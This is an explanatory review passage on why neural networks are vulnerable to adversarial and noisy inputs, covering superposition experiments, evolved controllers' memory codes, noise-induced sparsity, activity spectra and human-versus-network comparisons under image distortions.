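Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same structure in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class score and compared this with the change predicted from the class directions. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

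The last column of the table gives the correlation between measured and predicted effects, excluding the original class and the attacker's class. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 2/255.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Unaltered images | Noise, blur and similar corruptions | Under attack | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
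| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The narrower the bottleneck, the better the class directions predicted how an attack changed the other classes' scores. The correlation also rose in ResNet-50, from 0.33 to 0.80, while accuracy stayed above 94%, so low accuracy doesn't explain the pattern. Part of the pattern is to be expected, because all ten scores depend on the same few bottleneck activations. With only two activations, an attack can hardly raise "car" over "truck" without moving the other scores predictably. The correlation doesn't show that the attack needed this interference to succeed.

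Stevinson and colleagues note that accuracy under attack stays low while accuracy on corrupted images follows ordinary accuracy, which counts against the idea that narrow networks are fragile only because they have less capacity. A more serious difficulty is that reducing the overlap between class directions hardly protected the network. The average overlap fell from 0.61 with two dimensions to 0.12 with ten, but the network kept 20% of its ordinary accuracy under attack with the narrowest bottleneck and only 15% with the widest. Most of the fragility of these transformers must therefore have a source other than overlapping class directions. Overlapping features in earlier layers or fragile cues could be responsible, and this experiment cannot distinguish between them.

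The same structure can appear without a bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 dimensions in the layer before the scores and increased the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Between the weakest and strongest settings, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary regularisation can crowd the classes together even when the layer has plenty of dimensions. This comparison also concerns the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed.

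Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights arranged their classes similarly, with cats near dogs. When training started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images, the networks were almost perfectly accurate, and the order of their class directions varied at random. If the arrangement of classes determines how well attacks transfer, attacks should transfer less well between the pretrained networks. Measuring this would be a useful test on real images.

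### Changing superposition in a toy model

The link between superposition and adversarial examples goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which reported that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in a very small network. Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment. Their network compresses 100 features into 20 units and then tries to reconstruct all 100:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

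ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the constants in b suppress small interference. The network has no classes, so its error is the squared difference between x and x′. An attack adds a perturbation to the input to increase this error, with an L2 norm 10% of the average input's.

In a model this simple, we can measure superposition from the weights. Each stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing that sum by the model's 20 dimensions gives the number of features per dimension, and any value above 1 means superposition.

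Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through the data. They trained 30 networks, varying the average share of features present in an input from 100% down to 10%. Networks trained on rarer features stored more of them and were more vulnerable. The test inputs changed along with the training inputs, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparse inputs should, if anything, make a network look more robust, because fewer outputs are active and open to change.

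They also ran the experiment in the other direction and found that, with the same data, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In a pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference between features was half as large after adversarial training.

Vulnerability rose unevenly with superposition, dipping when the network stored its features in opposite pairs. Activating one feature in a pair pushes the reading of the other below zero, and ReLU removes the negative value, so an absent feature doesn't appear to be present. This protects the network only on tasks where negative interference is harmless. The four-class network also uses opposite pairs, but it compares scores, so lowering the score of class 1 helps the attacker.

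How the directions are arranged therefore matters, as well as how many there are. Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions, where classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If class 3 points halfway between them, its inner product with w₂ − w₁ is zero, and the best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2, the inner product is −√2, and changing the evidence for class 3 is the most effective part of the attack.

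Elimadi repeated the adversarial training result in the same toy model and asked which features the network dropped. In a second dataset, 30 features were strong, with values of up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values of up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, whereas ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. The settings made this outcome likely, because the attack's budget works out at about 1, five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so the network could not reconstruct those features under attack. The result clearly illustrates how robustness could reduce superposition, but it doesn't show that the fragile cues in photographs are weak in the same way.

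### Indirect measurements in trained networks

Nobody knows all the features in a trained image classifier, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns many directions and rebuilds a layer's activations from only a few of them at a time. If the layer stores many overlapping features, a few directions should reproduce its activations less accurately.

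Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. The more robust the network, the smaller the reconstruction error for the same number of active directions. They take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. But adversarial training changes what a network represents in many ways, some of which could make its activations easier to compress without reducing superposition. Shi and colleagues also see such untested alternatives as a limitation of this evidence.

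They also counted active directions on clean and attacked images. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 to 351 under a repeated gradient attack, as expected if attacks work by switching on many interfering features. Under the one-step attack, it rose only to 128. The comparison did not include images with random noise of the same size, so some of the increase may be a general response to unfamiliar inputs.

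Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained results that conflict with a simple link between robustness and less superposition. They calculated each direction's share pᵢ of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder, then combined the shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions have equal shares of the activation, F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because rarely used directions add less to F.

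Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of features in tasks with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose as much as fourfold in late ones. Narrowing the network weakened this pattern. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by discarding features if they don't.

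The two sets of ResNet-18 results may be compatible. ImageNet has 100 times as many categories as CIFAR-10, so the same network has less spare capacity on ImageNet. The two measures also differ, and both depend on how well the autoencoder finds the network's real features. A higher F means more interference only if a layer already holds more features than it has units. Still, Bereska and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a network must always reduce superposition to become robust.

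The evidence from language models is similarly indirect. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training the small language model GPT-2 with and without perturbations to the numbers that represent each piece of text. On a task of choosing between two names, the version trained with perturbations had 26% fewer active autoencoder directions at the relevant words. An attack increased its loss by 78% less, but its reconstruction error was only 2.65% lower. If reconstruction error tracks superposition, then superposition fell only slightly while robustness rose greatly, so much of the gain in robustness probably had another source.

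### Sufficient cause or primary cause

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Their synthetic task supports sufficiency well, since the vulnerability appears when classes have to share dimensions and disappears when they don't. Earlier experiments support the claim that superposition isn't necessary. Tanay and Griffin made a two-class linear classifier extremely fragile by letting it fit a few noisy images, even though such a classifier has a single score and no other class directions to interfere with it.

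Gorton and Lewis go further. They take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples, and argue that it could account for all their major properties. Perturbations would look like noise because they activate many unrelated features at once, and robust networks would lose accuracy because they have room for fewer features. If perturbations activate combinations of useful features, that would also explain why training on mislabelled images works. But fitting known results is a weak test, particularly when other explanations fit many of them too. *Toy Models of Superposition* was more cautious, declining to speculate about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

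A stronger test would vary how much the features overlap inside a large trained network, while keeping its features, size and training data the same, and measure the distance to the nearest errors. Researchers have no method for this. The bottleneck experiments come closest, but they control only the last layer, and accuracy under attack hardly changed. Shi and colleagues conclude that shared directions are linked to vulnerability in controlled examples, but it remains unresolved how common this mechanism is in deep networks generally.

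## Evolved controllers: concentrated and spread-out memories

In a network with only 16 nodes, researchers can record every internal state and measure how much information each node holds. In *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) did this for three kinds of network that control a simple simulated agent. They started from Jo and Bengio's suggestion that networks learn surface regularities, and Szegedy and colleagues' idea that meaning lies in a whole layer rather than in single units. They concluded that networks that spread information over many nodes are more vulnerable to noise.

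### Catching blocks from memory

The agent moves left and right along the bottom of a grid 16 squares wide, whose left and right edges connect. Blocks fall one at a time from 32 rows above, moving one square down and one square sideways at each step. The agent has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. The agent is six squares wide, with two upward-facing sensors at each end and a blind spot of two squares in the middle. A sensor reads 1 when part of a block is above it and 0 otherwise.

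A single reading is rarely enough to identify a block. If only the leftmost sensor reads 1, it could be under the right-hand edge of a small block or a large one. A small block above the blind spot gives four zeros, the same reading as no block at all. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) used the same sensors in an earlier version of the task and found that only three of the eight possible readings identify the block's size. The agent must therefore compare readings from at least two moments, which requires memory.

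### Logic gates, recurrent networks and evolution

Each network has four inputs for the sensors, two outputs for the motors and ten internal nodes that carry information from one step to the next. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami compared three designs:

- **Recurrent network:** each new value is a weighted sum of all four sensor readings and all ten internal values, passed through the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which keeps it between −1 and 1.
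- **LSTM (long short-term memory):** this recurrent network has a second stream of memory. Multipliers computed at each step set how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add.
- **Markov Brain:** its nodes hold only 0 or 1, and logic gates update them. Each gate reads one to four nodes, looks up their values in a table and writes the result into one to four nodes.

An XOR gate, for example, writes 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) explains that all the gates act at the same time, and that evolution can change their number, connections and tables. A Markov Brain's wiring can therefore stay sparse, whereas the other two designs connect everything to everything.

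A genome, a list of at least 5,000 numbers, specifies each network. In a Markov Brain, a particular pair of numbers marks the start of a gate, and the numbers after it give the gate's connections and table. In the other two designs, the genome gives the weights. Each generation has 100 agents, and those with higher scores tend to leave more offspring. Each number in an offspring's genome has a 0.5% chance of mutating, and longer stretches are sometimes copied or deleted.

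The agents faced all 64 combinations of two sizes, two directions and 16 starting positions. Each correct action multiplied an agent's score by 1.05 and each mistake divided it by 1.05, so replacing a correct action with a mistake lowered the score by about 9%. Evolution needs only this final score. Supervised training would need the right movement at every step, which the task doesn't supply, and no gradient method for Markov Brains was available.

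### Measuring what a node remembers

An internal node that copies a sensor holds information about the block, but it adds nothing to what the sensor already shows. Marstaller and colleagues therefore defined representation as the information that internal states hold about the world beyond what the sensors show:

R = H(W : B | S) = H(W : B) − I(W : B : S)

Here W is the state of the world, B is the internal states and S is the sensor readings. H(W : B) is the information that the world and the internal states share, and I(W : B : S) is the part common to all three. So R measures how much learning the internal states reduces uncertainty about the world for someone who already knows the sensor readings. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.

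Suppose all four sensors read 0, and the block is equally likely to be small or large. A node that is 1 for every large block and 0 for every small one has R = 1 bit. If the node is wrong 10% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and R is 0.53 bits. R is 0 for a node that copies a sensor, and for a camera's stored picture, because the sensors fully determine both.

Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami calculated R separately for each node and each of three facts about the block: its size, whether it was to the left or right of the agent, and its direction of movement. They treated these facts as the concepts the agent needed. The results form a table M with one row per concept and one column per node. An engineer would probably give each concept its own node, and smearedness measures how far a network departs from this.

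Take a node that holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size. For each pair of concepts, the overlap is the smaller of the two values:

min(0.2, 0.5) + min(0.2, 0.3) + min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7

A node with information about only one concept scores 0. Adding up the scores of all the nodes gives the first measure, which is the mixing of concepts within nodes:

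Σᵢ Σ min(Mⱼᵢ, Mₖᵢ), over all nodes i and all pairs of concepts j and k

The second measure is the spread of each concept across nodes:

Σᵢ Σ min(Mᵢⱼ, Mᵢₖ), over all concepts i and all pairs of nodes j and k

If four nodes each hold 0.5 bits about size, they form six pairs, so size adds 3 bits to the spread. The formulas in the 2018 paper are more reliable than the names, because the text uses "concept-smearedness" for several concepts in one node, while the equation with that label compares several nodes that hold one concept.

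### Smearedness and sensor noise

Hintze and colleagues ran evolution 400 times for each design, with 10,000 generations per run. They then took the networks that had reached a perfect score and tested each one 20 times at every noise level p. At every step, each sensor had a probability p of giving a random 0 or 1 instead of its real reading, so at p = 0.2 about 10% of readings were wrong.

| Design | Perfect networks, out of 400 | Smearedness, both measures | Robustness to sensor noise |
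|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Brain | 154 | Lowest | Highest |
| LSTM | 64 | Middle | Middle |
| Recurrent network | 130 | Highest | Lowest |

In Markov Brains, a few nodes came to store the block's direction early in evolution and kept that role. Recurrent networks stored it in nearly all their nodes. LSTMs were in between, and the amount of information about direction in their nodes kept changing as they evolved.

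The order in the table fits the conclusion that smeared memories are fragile, but it is limited evidence. Hintze and colleagues fitted their regression line to only three points, the averages of the three designs. If smearedness and robustness were unrelated, the three designs would still rank in exactly opposite orders on the two measures one time in six. Comparing brains within one design would be more informative, for example by checking whether more smeared Markov Brains failed more often than less smeared ones.

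The designs also differ in ways that could affect robustness directly. Markov Brains store binary values, while the other networks store continuous ones. In a recurrent network, a false sensor reading affects every node at the next step, but a Markov Brain may have no gate that uses that sensor. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, describe a Markov Brain that performed a harder version of the task perfectly without needing one of its four sensors. Sparse wiring could therefore reduce both smearedness and sensitivity to noise without either one causing the other.

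Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that they trained no network by gradient descent, and that a direct comparison with deep convolutional networks is still missing. The noise was random, whereas an adversary would look for the few false readings that do the most damage, which might change the ranking of the designs.

### Mixing without extra noise

A network can mix concepts within its nodes without making them harder to recover. Let A be +1 for a large block and −1 for a small one. Let B be +1 for a block moving right and −1 for one moving left, with all four combinations equally likely. Two nodes could store A and B separately, or they could store

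n₁ = (A + B)/√2 and n₂ = (A − B)/√2

Both nodes now mix both concepts, but a later layer can recover each one exactly:

A = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and B = (n₁ − n₂)/√2

For a large block moving left, n₁ is 0 and n₂ is 1.41, which gives A = 1 and B = −1.

If each node receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the error in A is the sum of the two noise values divided by √2. The sum has variance 2σ², and dividing the sum by √2 halves its variance to σ². The noise in A is therefore as large as it would be if A had its own node, and the same holds for B.

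If the sensors show neither size nor direction, both measures of smearedness rise from 0 with separate nodes to 1 bit with mixed ones, although the noise has the same effect on both. Each mixed node holds 0.5 bits about each concept, because half the time it is 0 and shows only whether A and B are equal or opposite. The mixed code is only a rotation of the separate one, so it involves no superposition.

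Other disturbances can affect the two codes differently. An adversary who can change each node by up to ε can shift the reading of A by ε with separate nodes and by 1.41ε with mixed ones. If the limit applies to the L2 norm of the whole change, the codes are equally robust. If one node fails completely, separate storage always loses one concept, while mixed storage keeps both half the time and loses both otherwise. Guessing the missing values gives 75% accuracy on average with either code.

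The example also shows why it is difficult to compare binary and continuous networks. In the 2012 study, Marstaller and colleagues converted continuous values to binary before calculating R, with 0 for negative values and 1 for all others. A large block then gives two 1s whether it moves left or right, so the converted values don't show the direction even though the network still holds it. In the same study, R was correlated with the final score across 200 Markov Brains (0.55) but not across 200 neural networks (−0.10). The conversion could be one reason for this difference, though Marstaller and colleagues suggest that memories are harder to form in neural networks.

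Networks trained by gradient descent can also spread a computation across units and still tolerate noise. Turcu and Abbott (2022), in *Sparse RNNs can support high-capacity classification*, trained recurrent networks to sort random patterns into two classes. Each unit received only one number from the pattern, so the units had to solve the task together. Each was connected to a small share of the other units, often 5% or 10%. The network's answer was the average activity of a small, randomly chosen group of units.

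Turcu and Abbott trained these networks without noise, then added random noise either to the input or to every unit at every step. Accuracy stayed high over a wide range of noise levels, and networks that had memorised fewer patterns tolerated more noise. These networks are sparsely wired but spread their computation widely, whereas the evolved networks had both sparse wiring and concentrated memories. Turcu and Abbott did not compare their networks with one that concentrated the same computation in a few units. The answer was less spread out than the computation, since they could not read it from units outside the output group.

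### Information that no single node holds

Both smearedness measures examine nodes one at a time, so they miss information that only a combination of nodes holds. Suppose the network needs to store a bit X. One node holds a random bit K, and another holds X XOR K. Each node is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever X is, so neither contains any information about X. Together they determine it exactly, because combining them by XOR removes K:

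(X XOR K) XOR K = X

Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. Bohm and colleagues found codes of this kind in Markov Brains that had evolved to repeat bits received one, three, five, seven and eight steps earlier. One network delayed a bit by XORing it with the next bit, then undid the XOR a step later. Simpler networks passed each bit from node to node and performed just as well.

The effect of noise depends on the code. Suppose each node has an independent 5% chance of flipping, and compare three ways of storing one bit:

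| Storage | Chance of reading the bit wrongly | Measured spread across nodes |
|---|---|---|
| One node | 5% | 0 bits |
| Two nodes combined by XOR | 9.5% | 0 bits |
| Three copies with a majority vote | 0.7% | 3 bits |

The XOR code fails whenever exactly one of its two nodes flips, so it is almost twice as fragile as a single node. The vote fails only when at least two copies flip. The vote is the most robust code and has the highest smearedness, while the XOR code is the most fragile and scores zero. Smearedness therefore can't distinguish useful backup copies from fragments that a network needs to combine. It may also underestimate the spread in Markov Brains, because a single gate can compute XOR but a weighted sum followed by tanh cannot.

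Bohm and colleagues instead measure fragmentation, the size of the smallest group of nodes that together predict a given fact. A bit stored with the XOR code has a fragmentation of 2. To follow information through a network, they draw an arrow to each node from every node needed to predict its next value. They use the number of arrows as a measure of complexity.

They then tested how mutations to the network itself affect its score. They made 100 mutated copies of each perfect block-catching network and divided the copies' average score by the original's. More complex networks lost more of their score, among both Markov Brains and recurrent networks. A complex Markov Brain may have more gates, and therefore more genes for a mutation to damage, but this can't explain the result for recurrent networks, whose genomes all specify the same number of weights.

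The comparison was within each design, so it avoids the main weakness of the three-point regression. The recurrent networks also stored their memories as binary values, so the difference between binary and continuous nodes didn't affect the result. But the number of arrows measures how complex the flow of information is rather than its smearedness, and the networks were disturbed by mutations rather than false sensor readings. The result suggests that complicated codes can be fragile, but it doesn't show whether they are fragile in noise.

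Some of the information may not be in the nodes. Even late in a block's fall, when the agents had usually settled on a movement, the nodes of perfect Markov Brains did not fully encode the block's size and direction. Bohm and colleagues suggest that a network may discard this information after using it, or that the agent's position may store it. In one case, the agent had moved to keep a certain kind of block above one sensor. A low R can therefore mean that the agent no longer needs the information, or that the information is stored outside the network.

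### Noise during evolution and training

The 2018 test added noise after evolution had finished. Kirkpatrick and Hintze (2019), in *The role of ambient noise in the evolution of robust mental representations*, studied noise that is present while networks evolve. Ragusa, Schossau and Hintze (2019), in *Controller Noise and the Evolution of Exploration and Exploitation*, added noise to the sensors, internal states and outputs of agents that had to explore and navigate. Low to moderate noise greatly improved the evolved agents.

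In networks trained by gradient descent, noise can change how the network represents its inputs. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, added Gaussian noise to images and trained networks to reconstruct the clean originals. The more noise they added, up to a limit, the fewer units were active for any one image. The training objective did not explicitly reward this sparse activity.

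This happens because ReLU switches a unit off when its weighted sum is below zero. If the sum is −2 without noise, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 will switch the unit on only about three times in 100,000. If the sum is 0, the same noise switches the unit on half the time and raises its average output to 0.2. Training therefore pushes the sums of most units far below zero. The sums of units that must be active move far above zero, so noise rarely switches them off, and these units specialise in different patterns.

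The sparse activity remained after Bricken and colleagues removed the noise. In one test, they classified CIFAR-10 images that a pretrained network had already converted into 256 numbers each. Training with moderate noise reduced the share of active units from 66% to 45%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 93.4% to 94.3%. In the second layer of a small language model, the share fell from 18% to 2% without a significant loss of performance. AlexNet, however, reached an accuracy of only about 62% on new images after training with noise, compared with 82% without it.

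Tanh units did not become sparse, because noise has little effect on them whether they are strongly on or strongly off. The evolved recurrent networks used tanh, so noise during their evolution would not necessarily have given them sparse memories. Sparse activity also differs from a concentrated memory, since a unit may be active for only 2% of images and still respond to several unrelated things. *Ignorance is bliss* reports that the penalty for keeping units active, as well as noise, influences how recurrent networks arrange their information.

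These experiments show that noise can cause sparse codes, but not that sparse codes protect a network from adversarial perturbations. Bricken and colleagues claim robustness only to random noise. Many attacks follow the gradient, and a unit that is off passes no gradient back to the pixels, so an attack can fail even when a small harmful perturbation exists. This problem is called gradient masking. Bricken and colleagues cite an earlier defence that kept only the most active units and seemed to work until other researchers broke it with different attacks.

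### The spectrum of activity

In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) changed how widely a network spreads its activity and then attacked the network. They described the spread by the network's spectrum, which lists the variance of the activations along their main directions, from largest to smallest. In a steep spectrum, a few directions account for nearly all the variation, while in a flat one, the activations vary equally along all directions.

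Their target came from recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, where the variance along the nth direction was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the tenth direction had about a tenth of the variance of the first. A theory for very large networks predicts that if the variance falls much more slowly than 1/n, tiny changes in an image can cause abrupt changes in activity.

Nassar and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

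(β/N) · Σ [ (λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1) ], from n = 10 upwards

N is the number of units in the layer, λₙ is the measured variance along direction n, γₙ is the target variance, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A direction with twice the target variance adds 2 to the sum, while one with half the target adds only 0.25. In the later directions, too much variance is therefore penalized more heavily than too little.

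On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units became significantly more robust to one-step and repeated gradient attacks without training on adversarial images. It also spread its activity over many more directions than the ordinary network. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that concentrated activity is more robust.

However, the spectrum doesn't show whether each concept has its own node, because rotating all the activations together leaves every variance unchanged. For example, the separate and mixed codes for A and B have the same spectrum but different smearedness. The MNIST experiment therefore measures how many directions a network uses, but not whether those directions line up with single nodes.

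Spreading activity too evenly made a fully connected network easier to attack. Nassar and colleagues forced a flat spectrum on the second of its three hidden layers, and correcting the last hidden layer's spectrum didn't restore robustness. When the second layer wasn't flattened, correcting only the last hidden layer made no difference, but applying the penalty to all three layers helped. In a convolutional network, correcting the last hidden layer alone was enough to help.

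Networks can also become robust without a 1/n spectrum. Nassar and colleagues trained some networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which directly limits how much a small change to the image can raise the loss. These networks withstood adversarial attacks better than those with the spectrum penalty, although their spectra did not follow 1/n. The difference was smaller with random noise, where convolutional networks with the spectrum penalty did better than those with the gradient penalty.

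## People, convolutional networks and transformers under the same distortions

A network's error on an altered image is evidence of surface learning only if people can still recognise the object. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) checked whether people could by giving them and three convolutional networks the same task under the same twelve distortions.

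The procedure was much like the one for the cat with elephant skin. Participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. The burst limits feedback between areas of the brain, which makes the comparison fairer because the networks pass information in only one direction. The networks were ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet. For each category, the researchers added up a network's probabilities for the matching ImageNet labels, and they took the category with the largest sum as the network's answer. Most experiments had five or six participants, who gave 82,880 answers in total.

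The networks did about as well as people on photographs in greyscale or opposite colours. People did slightly better at low contrast and after two changes to the image's Fourier components. People did much better with random noise, blur, photographs reduced to fine detail, rotation, and "eidolon" distortions, which jumble the parts of an image to an adjustable degree.

### Accuracy as the noise grows

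*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, gives exact figures for noise, with AlexNet and VGG-16 in place of two of the later networks. The researchers first turned each photograph grey and cut its contrast to 30%, so that the four pixels (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) became (0.41, 0.59, 0.50, 0.47). They then added an independent random value between −w and w to every pixel. The table's last column gives the noise width w at which accuracy fell to roughly 46%.

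| | No noise | w = 0.1 | Width for about 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 |

People tolerated between 3.5 and 6 times as much noise as the networks, although two of the networks were more accurate than people when there was no noise. General skill at the task therefore can't explain the human advantage.

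The networks also put most images into a single category. At w = 0.35, AlexNet classified 92% of the images as bottles and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 classified 62.5% as dogs. People kept using all 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues suggested, without testing the idea, that a network may treat the noise as part of the object and its texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object.

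### Noise training that doesn't carry over

People might have had more practice with poor images. In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues gave networks similar practice by training versions of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of image. Wherever human results were available, each network did much better than people on the distortion it had trained on. ResNet-50's design can therefore handle even strong noise.

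The skill did not carry over to other noise. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance (6.25%) on uniform noise, the kind in the table above. A network trained on uniform noise did just as badly on salt-and-pepper noise. Broader training hardly helped. Two more networks learned eight kinds of image at once, with one of these two noises left out. They reached high accuracy on everything they had trained on, but only 11–14% on the missing noise, where a network specialised for that noise scored above 70%.

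Uniform noise shifts every pixel a little, while salt-and-pepper noise destroys some pixels and leaves the rest exact. A network could learn to cope with salt-and-pepper noise by ignoring extreme values, but this would not help it with uniform noise. It would then have learned a regularity of the noise, and its high score would be little evidence that it had learned what a dog looks like. Jo and Bengio suspected this kind of superficial tolerance in their network trained on three kinds of filtered image.

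Geirhos and colleagues had no human results for salt-and-pepper noise and relied on informal comparisons, which suggested that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise. Human results do exist for uniform noise, which was used to test the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise. On eidolon distortions of medium strength, people scored 75.3% and the three networks in the 2017 study averaged 38.3%. Practice is unlikely to explain this difference, because hardly anyone sees these distortions in daily life.

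Noise training does sometimes carry over to a new kind of noise. Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on several kinds of noise, and the networks also learned to cope with impulse noise, which was not in their training and is much like salt-and-pepper noise. The test averaged over mild and strong impulse noise. How far noise training carries over probably depends on both the range of noise used in training and the strength of the noise in the test.

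### More training images

Three years later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and most of the earlier distortions (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, 2021). Ninety people gave 85,120 answers. The table shows some of the networks, with accuracy averaged over the 17 sets. The last column shows whether a network makes mistakes on the same images as people.

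| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, extra images | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| Small vision transformer | 1 million | 57.9% | 0.216 |
| Large vision transformer | 1 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP transformer | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
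| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

The large transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people on average. Noisy Student, a convolutional network that learned partly from labels produced by another network, beat people by a large margin. The size of the training set had the largest effect. ResNet-50 gained almost 12 points with the same design and more images, although its training method also changed.

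The figures from Geirhos and colleagues only weakly support their further claim that transformers trained on a million images are better than standard convolutional networks. The small transformer scored lower than DenseNet-201, a convolutional network that reached 62.1% after training on ImageNet alone. In a statistical model of all 52 networks, architecture by itself had no significant effect on accuracy, though it changed how much a network gained from more data.

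What the networks learned from the extra data is less clear. CLIP's 400 million training images came from the web and include many that are grey or low in contrast, so they probably covered some of these distortions. Geirhos and colleagues think it unlikely that they included many eidolon or conflict images. They also note that people might do better if they saw each image for more than 200 milliseconds.

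### Which images are hard

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still find different images difficult. To measure this, *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency as a way of comparing people and networks. If two observers are correct on shares p and q of the images, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

c = p · q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

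If they actually agree in this sense on a share a of the images, their error consistency is

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose two observers each get 80 of 100 images right. By chance, they would agree on 68. If both are wrong on the same 10 images and each is wrong alone on another 10, they agree on 80, and κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.375. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when both observers are very accurate. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they are never wrong on the same image.

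The networks of 2021 had made much less progress on this measure. ResNet-50's error consistency with people was about 0.21 with or without the extra 939 million images. Noisy Student was the most accurate network but agreed with people less than an ordinary ResNet-50 did. Wolff and colleagues later reported an error consistency of 0.43 between people on the same benchmark.

More accurate networks made more human-like mistakes on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, conflict images and blurred photographs, where people still outperformed the networks. On the other 12 sets of images, which included changes to noise, contrast and rotation, the mistakes of more accurate networks were no more human-like. The networks had apparently become robust to these distortions by using different cues from people.

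Adversarial training produced the opposite pattern. Geirhos and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with the largest perturbation budget was less accurate on these non-adversarial distortions than one trained without perturbations (50.1% versus 54.5%), but had higher error consistency with people (0.240 versus 0.178).

CLIP came closest to people, and experiments by Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from combining training on captions with a transformer. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels from CLIP was no more robust than a standard ResNet-50, so better labels don't explain the result. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 also did poorly, so training on captions is not enough by itself.

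### Networks that fail together

Networks agreed with one another far more than with people. Geirhos and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. They tested two predictions by comparing an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with four other networks. The table gives the error consistency of each pair.

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Painted style | Edges | Silhouettes | Conflict images |
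|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same photographs | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Small transformer, same photographs | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches, same photographs | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, stylised photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

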